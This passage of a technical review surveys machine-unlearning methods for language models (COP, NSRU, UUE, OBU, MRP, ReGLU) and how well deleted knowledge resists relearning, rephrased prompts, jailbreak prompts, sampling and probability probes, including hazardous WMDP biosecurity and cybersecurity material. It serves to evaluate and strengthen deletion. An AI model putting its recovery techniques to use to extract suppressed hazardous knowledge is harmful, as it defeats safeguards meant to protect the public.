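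Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, rule out the overlap. They train a separate adapter for each request, then use singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks the update into its input and output directions, to find the inputs it responds to. The next adapter cannot use any of those input directions. This constraint applies throughout training, so the optimizer can search for the best solution still available. Projecting an adapter after training would be simpler, but it could move the adapter far from a good solution. The developer can then merge all the adapters into the weights. Without the constraint, the merged adapters would interfere with one another and could also accumulate intruder dimensions.

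They tested this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of images. They made the model forget 30 classes, one per request. For each class, they trained a rank-4 adapter on the final layer to recognize it, then subtracted the adapter from the weights. The classifier's accuracy was 60.39% before unlearning.

| Requests | Retained classes, plain merging | Forgotten classes, plain merging | Retained classes, orthogonal | Forgotten classes, orthogonal |
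|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8% | 0.0% | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| 10 | 37.6% | 1.2% | 57.2% | 48.4% |
| 20 | 25.2% | 0.3% | 58.2% | 48.0% |
| 30 | 12.7% | 0.8% | 58.1% | 53.8% |

The constraint preserved the retained classes almost completely, but mostly because it prevented the unlearning. After 30 requests, the model still recognized the "forgotten" classes nearly as well as the retained ones. A shortage of free directions cannot fully explain this, because forgetting was already weak when the first five adapters had used at most 20 of the layer's 64 input directions. The classes probably share many features, so protecting the first few deletions would have taken away directions that later ones needed.

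### Protecting earlier gradients

A more direct approach is to estimate how an update would change the forget loss of an earlier request. If g is the gradient of that loss and Δθ is the new weight change, the loss changes by approximately g·Δθ. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* proposes ONPO, which stores gradients from earlier requests and projects each new NPO update to be orthogonal to them, making g·Δθ zero. On TOFU, ONPO balanced forgetting and general ability better than gradient ascent or ordinary NPO did.

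The approximation is reliable only for small steps, and the true gradient shifts as the weights change, so a stored gradient goes out of date. Stored gradients also take a lot of memory. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, one gradient contains about 4.2 million numbers.

### Continual Orthogonal Projection, step by step

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, October 2026) introduces Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), which protects the inputs to each layer instead of the gradients. COP works with any unlearning objective that trains by gradient steps.

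The derivation starts from drift. Let Lᵢ be the forget loss of request i and θᵢ the weights just after that request. When request k begins, the weights are θₖ₋₁ and the old loss has drifted by

aᵢ = Lᵢ(θₖ₋₁) − Lᵢ(θᵢ)

The developer should keep this drift close to zero in both directions. An increase partly restores the deleted knowledge, and a decrease means further forgetting, which can cost the model general ability. After another small change Δθ, the drift is approximately

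aᵢ + gᵢ·Δθ

where gᵢ is the gradient of Lᵢ at the current weights. An update with gᵢ·Δθ = 0 leaves the drift where it is, but it cannot correct drift that has already occurred.

Computing gᵢ again would require the earlier forget set, which the developer may have had to delete. COP avoids this by using the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. For a single example, the gradient for W is δxᵀ, where δ measures how the loss responds to the layer's output. If an update changes the matrix by ΔW, the layer's contribution to gᵢ·Δθ is the average, over the earlier forget set, of

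δᵀ(ΔW x)

The update appears here only through ΔW x, the change in the layer's output for that input. If ΔW x = 0 for every input from the earlier forget set, the expression is zero, whatever δ is. This condition is stricter than necessary, because contributions from different examples could also cancel. But it protects each example separately, works for any differentiable loss, and requires only the inputs.

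To enforce the condition, COP stores a matrix V for each layer. Its columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and together they span the inputs to protect. The matrix P = VVᵀ then picks out the part of any vector that lies in this protected subspace. If G is the ordinary gradient for the layer, COP trains with

G̃ = G(I − P)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. For any protected input, Px = x, so G̃x = 0 and the training step does not alter the layer's output. In the worked example, V contains the single direction (1, 0), and the formula turns (0.3, 0.4) into (0, 0.4).

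G includes the gradients from both the retain set and the new forget set. Including the retain gradient matters because training on retained data can itself bring back forgotten facts. COP lets that training repair the model only in directions that earlier deletions did not use.

After each request, the developer runs the forget set through the model once more and collects the inputs to every layer. COP subtracts the part that V already covers, uses SVD to find the main directions of the rest, and adds those to V, up to a fixed limit per request. With 256 directions, V holds 524,288 numbers for the layer described above, one eighth the size of one stored gradient. The developer then no longer needs the forget set, but the stored directions still derive from data that someone asked to have deleted.

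### When the protection is exact

The argument about drift applies only to small steps. Theorem 1 in the paper gives a stronger guarantee for steps of any size, under these assumptions:

- Training changes only the weights of linear layers, and every change satisfies ΔW V = 0.
- COP never removes a direction from the protected subspace.
- For the forgotten example in question, the input to every layer lies entirely within the subspace saved after its deletion.

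Under these assumptions, the model's output for that example stays exactly the same through any number of later requests. The proof goes layer by layer. The first linear layer receives the same input as before, and its weights have changed only in directions orthogonal to this input, so its output is the same. The next layer then receives the same input too, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the final output.

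Belieni and colleagues' experiments did not meet all these assumptions. They kept at most 256 new directions per request and discarded the rest. They also trained embeddings and normalization weights, which COP does not project. Low-precision arithmetic added small rounding errors.

They also used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each entry of the gradient after the projection. Suppose the protected direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the projected gradient is (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to it. On its first step, AdamW divides each entry by its own size, giving (1, −1). This is no longer at right angles to the protected direction, so the response to the protected input changes by 0.2 times the learning rate. Projecting the optimizer's final step instead of the gradient would avoid this.

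### Results on TOFU and RWKU

The researchers tested COP with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and training towards refusals, each combined with training on a retain set. On TOFU, they deleted knowledge of ten invented authors in five requests of two. On RWKU, they deleted knowledge of 20 real people in five groups of four. They updated the full model rather than an adapter. They also tested O3 and ALKN.

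Wuerkaixi and colleagues designed ALKN to prevent cascading degradation. Like CATA, it fine-tunes a model on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change. It uses masks to direct different requests to different weights, and it unlearns facts less strongly when the model has already partly forgotten them.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after the fifth request. Utility combines several scores on material the model should still know. Memorization is the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that the model predicts correctly, given the preceding part of the answer. Arrows show the change from the ordinary method to the version with COP.

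| Method | TOFU utility | TOFU memorization | RWKU utility | RWKU memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.667 | 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.66 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.224 → 0.566 | 0.12 → 0.71 | 0.366 → 0.485 | 0.09 → 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.456 → 0.571 | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.603 → 0.605 | 0.30 → 0.20 |
| SimNPO | 0.554 → 0.600 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.620 → 0.720 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Refusals | 0.056 → 0.477 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.559 → 0.569 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
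| O3 | 0.639 | 0.91 | 0.062 | 0.45 |
| ALKN | 0.040 | 0.17 | 0.156 | 0.37 |

COP raised utility in every pair, with large gains on TOFU. The pattern was the same for a smaller TOFU model with one billion weights, where COP raised utility after gradient ascent from 0.159 to 0.461.

The effect on forgetting is less favourable. On TOFU with the three-billion-parameter model, every COP version retained more of the deleted answers than its ordinary counterpart, partly because gradient ascent had damaged the ordinary model so badly that it could answer very little. The researchers had a retrained control for TOFU but used it only to choose training settings, so it is unclear whether 0.56 or 0.71 is close to the right level.

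Some of the pairs also differ in more than the projection. COP has nothing to protect during the first request, so versions with and without it should be almost identical after that request if their settings are the same. But for NPO on RWKU, the overlap between the model's replies and the deleted answers after the first request was 0.28 without COP and 0.04 with it. The researchers chose the settings for each version separately, which must explain at least part of this difference.

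SimNPO on RWKU is a fairer comparison. Both versions had a utility of about 0.72 after the first request. Four requests later, the ordinary version had dropped to 0.620 while the COP version was still at 0.720, with almost the same memorization in both. RWKU utility partly measures performance on the retained questions used for training, which explains why many of these scores are higher than the original model's. All the results come from a single random seed.

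O3 did much worse here than in its developers' tests. On TOFU, it preserved utility but left most of the answers it was meant to delete. Wu and colleagues also found that it left much of the target knowledge. Belieni and colleagues suggest that its detector missed many questions about forgotten authors, so the original model answered them. On RWKU, its utility collapsed. The forgotten and retained questions there are all short and about famous people, so the detector may have treated the retained ones as forgotten too.

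The results for ALKN also conflict. Wuerkaixi and colleagues report that it preserved more than 95% of the model's utility, whereas Belieni and colleagues saw utility fall almost to zero on TOFU. The two groups measured utility differently, and Belieni and colleagues fixed several of ALKN's settings and tried only a few combinations of the rest. They also argue that changing different weights for each request does not guarantee separate effects, because every input passes through the whole network.

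### Did the early deletions last?

These experiments cannot answer that question, because each forgetting score is an average over all the requests processed so far. Suppose every request has a memorization score of 0.10 just after its own deletion, and the first request's score later rises to 0.30. After five requests the average is 0.14, and this small increase would disappear if the other four were forgotten a little more thoroughly.

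The questions included in the average also change. On TOFU, the original one-billion-weight model's overlap with the deleted answers fell from 0.92 to 0.83 between the first request and the fifth, even though the model itself was unchanged, because it found questions about the later authors harder to answer word for word.

For the ordinary versions of gradient ascent and NPO, average memorization fell over the five TOFU requests in both model sizes. These averages do not show whether any early deletion was weakening. To test this, researchers would need to report the score for each request separately after every later one, as Lin and colleagues did for their image classes. The clear problem in the averages is a steady loss of utility, and COP made the most difference there.

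### Running out of directions

Each request permanently uses up some of the directions in which later updates can move. If COP adds at most 256 directions per request, the number of protected directions in a layer with d inputs after k requests is at most

min(d, 256k)

For a layer with 2,048 inputs, five requests could use 1,280 directions and eight could use all 2,048. After that, G(I − P) is zero for every gradient, and COP cannot change the layer. Layers with more inputs could handle more requests, and requests with less varied text would use fewer directions.

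A later deletion can also fail before the space is full, because the projected gradient is zero if all the deletion's inputs already lie in the protected subspace. This could easily happen when someone asks a company to delete more material of a kind it has already processed.

The small image classifier illustrates the limit. Its final layer has 64 inputs and each adapter can use four, so by a simple count the space should run out after 16 requests. Rahulamathavan and colleagues found that the free space stopped shrinking at about that point, although roughly 23 directions were still free. Forgetting did not improve after that, but accuracy on the retained classes held up until about the 24th request.

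A developer can make the space last longer by adding fewer directions each time. With a limit of 16 directions per request, the 2,048-input layer would have room for at least 128 requests. But Belieni and colleagues found that smaller limits lowered utility on TOFU, especially for gradient ascent and refusal training. Combining several people's requests into one would also save space, since the limit is the same however many people a request covers. A larger group may need more directions for the same protection, though.

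### Training without the projection

COP restricts only updates that apply the projection, so someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it in the ordinary way can change the weights in any direction. Theorem 1 does not cover that training. Under the theorem, COP preserves whatever state the original deletion achieved, so if that deletion only suppressed the knowledge, COP merely keeps it suppressed.

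Belieni and colleagues ran no relearning tests or extraction attacks, and they measured forgetting with the same questions they had used for unlearning. They warn that COP alone does not certify deletion or ensure legal compliance.

COP might still make some deletions harder to reverse. After the first request, it protects the main directions of that request's inputs, and later requests with similar wording probably share many of them. Later deletions would then be limited to less prominent directions. Xiao and colleagues found that relearning reverses changes along such directions more slowly. If that also applies here, later deletions should resist relearning better than the first one, which COP leaves unconstrained. Researchers could check this by relearning each request separately and comparing how quickly the answers return.

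## Does keeping updates away from retained knowledge make forgetting last?

There is little evidence that keeping updates away from retained knowledge makes forgetting last. Several recent methods keep the unlearning update out of the directions a model uses for retained data, which helps the model keep its other abilities. Two methods of this kind have been tested for relearning. In one test, the model had forgotten so little that there was almost nothing to recover. The other test used a method that blocks activations instead of restricting a weight update.

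Continual Orthogonal Projection protects the inputs of earlier deletions, so its guarantee concerns forgetting. The methods in this second family use the same algebra but build the protected subspace from data that the model should keep. An update of the form ΔW = E(I − P), where P projects onto the protected subspace, leaves the layer's output unchanged for every retained input in that subspace. It does not guarantee how much the forgotten answers change, or how easily later training can reverse that change.

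### From important weights to important directions

An early attempt to aim adapters at the forget set protected no subspace at all. Low-rank Knowledge Unlearning (LoKU), which Cha and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces gradient ascent with an "inverted hinge loss":

1 + p(correct token) − p(most likely other token)

This loss stays between 0 and 2, and it mainly promotes the runner-up instead of the whole vocabulary. Through an ordinary adapter it needed many training steps, so Cha and colleagues start the adapter from the weights that matter most to the forget set. They measure this with Fisher information:

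F = average of (∂ log p / ∂w)²

A large F means that a small change to the weight w greatly changes the model's predictions. The method computes F on the forget set and on the retain set, takes the ratio, and builds the starting adapter from a low-rank approximation of the original matrix that prioritizes entries with a high ratio. The evaluation measured computing cost and the model's performance after unlearning, but not resistance to relearning.

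Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, object to working with single weights. Models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts share dimensions, which is called superposition. A weight that matters to the forget set may therefore also serve retained knowledge, or knowledge that neither the forget set nor the retain set covers. Their method, ReGLU, works with directions in the activations instead. This probably reduces the overlap but cannot remove it, because with more concepts than dimensions, the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

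ReGLU first collects a layer's outputs h on both datasets and computes

C = (1 − β) · C_F − β · C_R

where C_F and C_R are the averages of hhᵀ over the forget set and the retain set. The top r eigenvectors of C, which form the columns of Q, are directions that the forget set uses heavily and the retain set uses little. The adapter starts with B = Q and A = QᵀW. During training, ReGLU adds the penalty

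‖BᵀP_B‖²

where the columns of P_B are the main directions of the retained outputs. Both steps act on the output side of the layer. A retained input can still pass through A and alter the output, but the penalty pushes that alteration away from the directions that retained outputs normally occupy.

The penalty only partly separates the columns of B from the retained directions. On a scale where 1 means they are at right angles, ReGLU scored 0.87 and LoKU's starting point led to 0.70. Random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would score above 0.999, so considerable overlap remained.

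ReGLU nevertheless produced better forgetting than LoKU's initialization at similar utility. With the inverted hinge loss on Llama-2-7B, TOFU's statistical test could not distinguish the ReGLU model from the retrained control after it forgot 1% or 10% of the authors (p-values of about 0.2 and 0.08), but easily distinguished them at 5%. Models using LoKU's initialization failed the test at all three sizes. ReGLU also took far less computation to set up, about 0.5 GPU-hours for the largest forget set compared with 23 for LoKU. The main experiments tested the models with questions after unlearning but did not retrain them.

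### Adapters that ignore retained inputs

The null space of a set of vectors contains every direction at right angles to all of them. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, confine an adapter to the null space of retained activations. Their method, NSRU, uses the update

ΔW = (α/r) · B A (I − UUᵀ)

The columns of U are the main directions of the retained inputs to the layer. The projection removes the part of each input that lies along these directions before the input reaches the adapter. Training rewards a prepared safe reply to each forget question, lowers the probability of the original answer, and preserves performance on the retain set.

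Ju and colleagues removed one component at a time while unlearning ten TOFU authors from Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, retained overlap measures how much the model's answers about the other authors overlap with the correct ones.

| Version | Extraction strength | Retained overlap | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.626 |
| Full NSRU | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| Without the projection | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.612 |
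| Without the retain loss | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.000 |

The projection improved utility, while extraction strength was zero with or without it. It also brought the model's truth ratios closer to those of the retrained control, but the two still differed significantly on TOFU's test (p ≈ 0.000001). Utility collapsed without the retain loss, even with the projection in place. One likely reason is that U covers few of the inputs that occur in practice. NSRU builds U from one vector per retained example, taken at the last token of the question, and keeps at most 128 directions per layer.

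On WMDP, NSRU cut Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. Translating the questions into three other languages did not raise accuracy, and with jailbreak prompts it reached at most 26.6% in biosecurity and 29.5% in cybersecurity. Ju and colleagues did not test relearning, and stability under new prompts is weak evidence that forgetting would survive it. In an experiment from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent cut a model's score from 78.9 to almost zero. Paraphrases, a jailbreak and worked examples from the forget set left the score near zero, but relearning raised it to 78.2.

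Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, use a similar projection but avoid training the adapter step by step. Their method, UUE, inserts a square matrix after the feed-forward part of selected layers. The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and becomes I + E. They choose E to minimize

‖(I + E)H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖E‖², subject to E = EN

The columns of H_F are activations from the forget set. Those of A_F are the same activations after an adjustment that makes the original answers more likely, so the first term pushes the model towards the opposite of A_F. N projects onto directions that retained activations hardly use. Because it multiplies E on the right, it filters the adapter's input, as in NSRU. The problem has an exact solution:

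E = −(H_F + A_F) H_Fᵀ N (H_F H_Fᵀ N + λI)⁻¹

A low-rank version, UUE-L, writes the update as the product of two thin matrices and N, and trains the thin matrices.

The protection is approximate. If H_R holds the retained activations and γ is the cut-off for "hardly use", the effect of an update E on retained data is bounded by ‖E H_R‖ ≤ √γ · ‖E‖. A smaller γ protects retained data better but leaves fewer directions for forgetting. In the extreme case where N H_F = 0, no permitted update can change the forget set's activations. On Zephyr-7B, UUE lowered biosecurity accuracy from 64.5% to 37.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on related MMLU subjects from 60.8% to 48.7%.

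Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could detect the forget set in the training data, but did not test relearning. They kept the adapter separate, so removing it restores the original computation. A developer could prevent this removal by multiplying the adapter into the linear layer just before it.

### Pairing harmful questions with harmless ones

Retained data from general text may not cover the harmless knowledge closest to the hazardous material. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders and attackers use much of the same vocabulary. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) therefore uses pairs of questions from the same field, one hazardous and one harmless. The protected directions V are computed from the activations at every token of 2,076 harmless questions. In the main tests, they cover at least 95% of the activations'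 squared size.

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) has two versions, and both project on the input side of the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. The first trains an adapter with a bounded form of gradient ascent:

ΔW = (α/k) · B A (I − VVᵀ)

where k is the adapter's rank. The other version needs no training:

W′ = W − W P_f (I − VVᵀ)

Here P_f projects onto the main directions of hazardous text. The formula subtracts the layer's response along those directions, except for inputs in the protected subspace.

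The trained version changed Qwen3.5-4B's responses to hazardous questions much more than its knowledge. The share of these questions it answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, while it still answered every harmless question. But its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Granite-4.2-3B's accuracy on those questions fell much further, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Ronchetti concludes that OBU mainly steers models towards refusal and does not erase the underlying facts.

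To test relearning, Ronchetti fine-tuned the unlearned Qwen models for 100 steps on 200 passages of hazardous cybersecurity text that were not used in unlearning. The original model's accuracy was 49.37%.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Loss to recover | Steps to recover half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter without projection | 47.26% | 2.11 points | 30 |
| OBU adapter | 48.16% | 1.21 points | not reached in 100 |
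| OBU without training | 48.36% | 1.01 points | not reached in 100 |

The unprojected model reached 48.54% at step 30 and 49.82% at step 100. Neither OBU model showed any upward recovery.

The projection's apparent advantage is based on tiny losses. On a test of 1,987 questions, 1.21 points is about 24 questions and 1.01 points is about 20. The sampling error of a single accuracy score on a test this size is about 1.1 points, although comparing models on the same questions reduces it. Ronchetti acknowledges the narrow margin. Accuracy was also the wrong quantity to track, since OBU mainly affected refusals and the relearning results do not include the refusal rate.

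A prompting experiment suggests that protecting harmless knowledge can leave a way to recover hazardous knowledge. Ronchetti placed one harmless question and its answer before each hazardous question. The share of hazardous questions that the OBU adapter model answered rose from 1.5% to 15.8%, while for the unprojected model it fell from 4.2% to zero. Ronchetti's explanation is that unlearning without the projection had damaged the model's ability to use the harmless example. A model that keeps this ability can also be prompted by the example to answer the hazardous question.

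### Projecting the activations instead of the update

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, have the best relearning result in this group. Their method, MRP, leaves the original weights alone and multiplies the activations that leave selected layers by

P = I − QᵀQ

The rows of Q are the directions to erase. To choose them, the researchers take activations from forget examples, subtract the part in the span of 200 retained examples, and keep the two main directions of what remains. Training then adjusts Q. Each new deletion adds two more directions.

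The projection is irreversible as an operation, as Wu, Wei and colleagues say, but its effect on the model can be undone. If Q is (0, 1), the projection turns both (3, 4) and (3, 9) into (3, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both. But earlier layers still compute the second number, and further training could make them encode the same information in the first position. Anyone who has the model's files can also delete the projection, just as they could delete a separate adapter.

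In the relearning test, the researchers made LLaMA-2-7B forget a category of school biology questions called "Genes to traits", then fine-tuned it for five passes on two other biology categories, "Classification" and "Heredity". Most methods brought accuracy on the forgotten category below 0.4, close to the 0.35 or so expected from guessing. After one pass of fine-tuning, accuracy on that category exceeded 0.45 for most of the competing methods, which were gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, O3 and EUL (which adds extra unlearning layers). After five passes, it was 0.506 for the most resistant competitor and 0.383 for MRP. The researchers repeated each experiment three times with different layers.

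The gap is much larger than in Ronchetti's test, but there was no retrained control. Questions about heredity can teach a model about genes, so some of the competitors' gains may be new learning. MRP may have stayed near chance because the projection, which presumably remained in place, blocks directions the model needs to answer any genetics question, including questions about facts it has just learned. That would be useful protection as long as nobody removes the projection, but it wouldn't show that the old facts are gone. The test also doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping Q away from retained data, because it includes no version of MRP without that step.

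The paper also gives a direct example of later deletions reviving knowledge that a language model had unlearned. Gradient ascent lowered biology accuracy from 0.640 to 0.363, but accuracy rose to 0.411 after the model unlearned chemistry and to 0.447 after it unlearned physics.

### Can training on retained data undo a projected update?

For a single linear layer, under strict conditions, training on retained data cannot undo an update that does not disturb that data. The gradient from one example is δxᵀ, as in the derivation of Continual Orthogonal Projection, so δxᵀ(I − P) = 0 if the input x lies entirely in the protected subspace. Plain gradient descent on such examples therefore never moves the weights in the directions that unlearning used. The toy model with weights (1, −3) behaved this way when trained on the harmless question (3, 0).

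Real retained text meets these conditions only approximately. NSRU's subspace covers 90% of the squared size of its sampled vectors and OBU's covers 95%, so part of each gradient can still reach the unlearning update. AdamW's rescaling can have the same effect.

A forgotten answer can also become more likely when later training leaves the unlearning update unchanged. Suppose later training changes the weights to (2, −3), raising the harmless question's score from 3 to 6 and the score of the forgotten question, (3, 1), from 0 to 3. A retrained control would gain the same 3 points, so this rise alone would not show that the fact had survived in the weights.

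ReGLU offers less protection, even in theory, because it constrains the output side of its adapter. Retained inputs can have a large component along the adapter's input directions, so training on them can change the weights along those directions.

The larger problem is that later training can use data outside the retained set. As with Continual Orthogonal Projection, the constraint applies only to the developer's own updates. A projected update can affect the forget set only if that set has activations outside the protected subspace. Text that resembles the forget set will usually have such activations too, so training on it updates the weights along the directions that unlearning changed.

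The theory of Xiao, Xu and colleagues predicts slower reversal along directions where activations on the relearning text vary less, which gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that, along one of the directions used for unlearning, the variance of the activations is 0.01 for retained text and 1 for text like the forget set. Training on retained text would then take 100 times as many steps to reverse the change. ReGLU deliberately picks directions with this kind of contrast, although on the output side. If the theory applies, such methods should resist training on retained data fairly well but have no special resistance to training on related hazardous text.

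Dang and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Their unlearned models recovered hazardous knowledge from small samples of WMDP text but not from Wikipedia, the retain data.

There is also evidence that unlearning can both limit damage and resist relearning. Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that one method can do both. In tests by Xiao, Xu and colleagues, adding CIR to MLP Breaking roughly halved biosecurity accuracy after relearning on most of the forget set, which is a much harder test than training on retained data. The two aims are compatible if unlearning uses directions that are minor in both the forget set and retained text. A subspace built only from retained data cannot ensure this, because a direction that is minor in retained text may be one of the forget set's main directions.

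## What can be detected without retraining the model?

Tests that don't change the weights can show that knowledge survived unlearning, but they cannot show that it is gone. A tester can rephrase the questions, sample many answers, compare the probabilities of right and wrong answers, or intervene in the model's internal computation. NSRU withstood translated questions and jailbreak prompts, but these only test a model from the outside, and knowledge they miss can still be found inside the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting.

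### Rephrased questions

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that do well on a standard benchmark still produce the deleted facts when asked other questions. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, trained Llama-3.2-3B on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods to it. SPUL and ICUL leave the weights unchanged. SPUL adds learned vectors to the prompt, and ICUL adds examples that include a wrong answer to the question. The other four methods are NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO. AltPO discourages the forgotten answers and rewards plausible alternatives.

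They first measured forget quality, the p-value of TOFU's statistical test. A value near 1 means the test found almost no difference from a retrained control. Both prompt-based methods scored below 0.01 when the model had to forget 20 authors, so the researchers continued with the other four methods, using models that had forgotten two authors.

A second language model rewrote each of the 40 questions about these authors in eight styles. Some versions used role-play or claimed authority, some were multiple-choice, and some asked the model to complete a passage. If an attempt failed, the second model revised it and tried again. A third model, trained on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success.

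| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Success with direct questions | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Success with claimed authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Success with multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Success with completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Average over all eight styles | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

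The model without unlearning averaged 87.5%, so by this measure unlearning had achieved very little. Microsoft Research's post about the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between whether knowledge looks forgotten and whether it resists recovery.

Clever prompting may explain less of this gap than the post suggests, because direct questions worked about as well as most of the elaborate styles. Much of the gap may instead come from comparing two different kinds of score. Forget quality is based on the probability of a paraphrased right answer relative to several wrong ones, not on what the model writes, so a model can match the control on forget quality and still write out the original answer.

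The success rates are probably also too high. One person checked ten replies without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with the verdict on seven. Two of the three errors were plausible but false answers that had counted as successes, and the third was a correct answer that scored 0.19. Retrying makes false successes more common, because the search continues until a reply scores high enough, even if that reply is wrong. Gupta and colleagues defend the scoring by citing its 0.92 correlation with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. But TOFU answers often repeat the wording of the question, so a false answer can also overlap with the true one.

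Some answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a SimNPO model correctly stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but his surname means "the Kuwaiti". The main results don't include a success rate for a retrained control, which would show how often guessing alone succeeds. Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the leakage, though. Questions that are easy to guess should leak under every method, but the correlations between methods in how much each question leaked ranged only from −0.02 to 0.29.

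### When a rephrased question finds nothing

The same researchers translated the questions into seven languages. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) passed their threshold for a leak, this time based on ROUGE-L. The leak rate was 10% in German under all four methods, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This pattern suggests a problem with the measurement, so the low overall rate is weak evidence that the facts were hard to reach in other languages. If the replies were in the language of the question and were scored against English answers, a correct reply in Japanese would share no words with the reference.

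The model had learned the facts in English and may never have been able to state them in Hindi. Failure to recover a fact is evidence of unlearning only if the same test recovered it before unlearning.

The way a model picks its words can also hide a leak. Most evaluations use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Chatbots normally draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. *Leak@k* reports that almost all existing unlearning methods look successful under greedy decoding but reliably leak sensitive information under ordinary sampling. It proposes a metric for how likely forgotten knowledge is to reappear when a tester takes several samples. If one reply reveals a fact with probability q, and replies are independent, the chance that at least one of k replies reveals it is

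1 − (1 − q)^k

A fact that appears in 2% of replies has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 replies, and a company with many users can easily generate that many. But a control model that has never seen the data also has more chances to guess right as the number of samples grows, so the comparison should give both models the same number.

### When a right answer proves little

If a model could have obtained a fact in another way, a correct answer does not show that the fact survived unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) studies facts as parts of a network and finds that a model can often use related facts to infer one that appears to be erased. These related facts can be enough even if the model assigns them low confidence. For example, a model that no longer encodes where a violinist was born could still correctly answer "Lyon" if it retains the facts that she grew up in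 the house where she was born and that the house is in Lyon.

This is still a privacy failure for the violinist, but a retrained control could make the same inference. To prevent it, the developer would have to add the related facts to the forget set, but the request might not cover them.

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) that some evaluations, whether they use prompts or fine-tuning, give the model so much new information that they reteach it the fact it was supposed to have unlearned. They also show that results vary greatly between tasks, so a finding on one benchmark may not hold on another. Among other things, they recommend a principle of minimal information injection, which means that a test should give the model as little new information as possible.

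An earlier definition of memorization, based on compression, is useful here. It counts a text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model reproduce it. A long prompt could encode most of the answer, but if a ten-token prompt produces a hundred tokens of a novel, the model must be drawing on its weights. The definition works less well for short facts, such as a three-token name, because almost any question about them is longer than the answer.

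### The probability of the right answer

Anyone who holds the weights can compute the probability of every possible reply, including replies that the model would almost never write. This matters for multiple-choice benchmarks such as WMDP, where a model normally answers A, B, C or D. To answer correctly, it must retrieve the answer, match it to an option and produce the right letter. If unlearning breaks only the last two steps, accuracy falls to chance even though the model can still retrieve the answer. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that such scores may also obscure how a model behaves when it writes freely.

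In work for an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026) examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) gives figures from the work in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026). The researchers left out the multiple-choice letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

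Suppose the log-probability of the right answer is −20 and those of three wrong answers are −24, −25 and −27. If unlearning lowers all four by 100, the model will practically never write any of them, but the right answer will still rank first. Tests that sample the model's output would not detect this ranking, however many samples the tester took.

Ranking the right answer first is weaker evidence than writing it. Chance gives 25%, and a model can do better than chance by favouring answers that sound typical of the subject. The test also uses questions the model used to get right, and it probably answered some of them using such cues. WMDP has no retrained control to show how much the cues contribute. A model that ranks the right answer first on 80% of these questions has very probably kept knowledge, but a score just above half is harder to interpret.

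A low ranking for the right answer does not show that the knowledge is gone either. Nine of the 23 models did not rank the right answer first on most of their old questions, but in some of these the knowledge may be better hidden.

### Two ways to hide an answer

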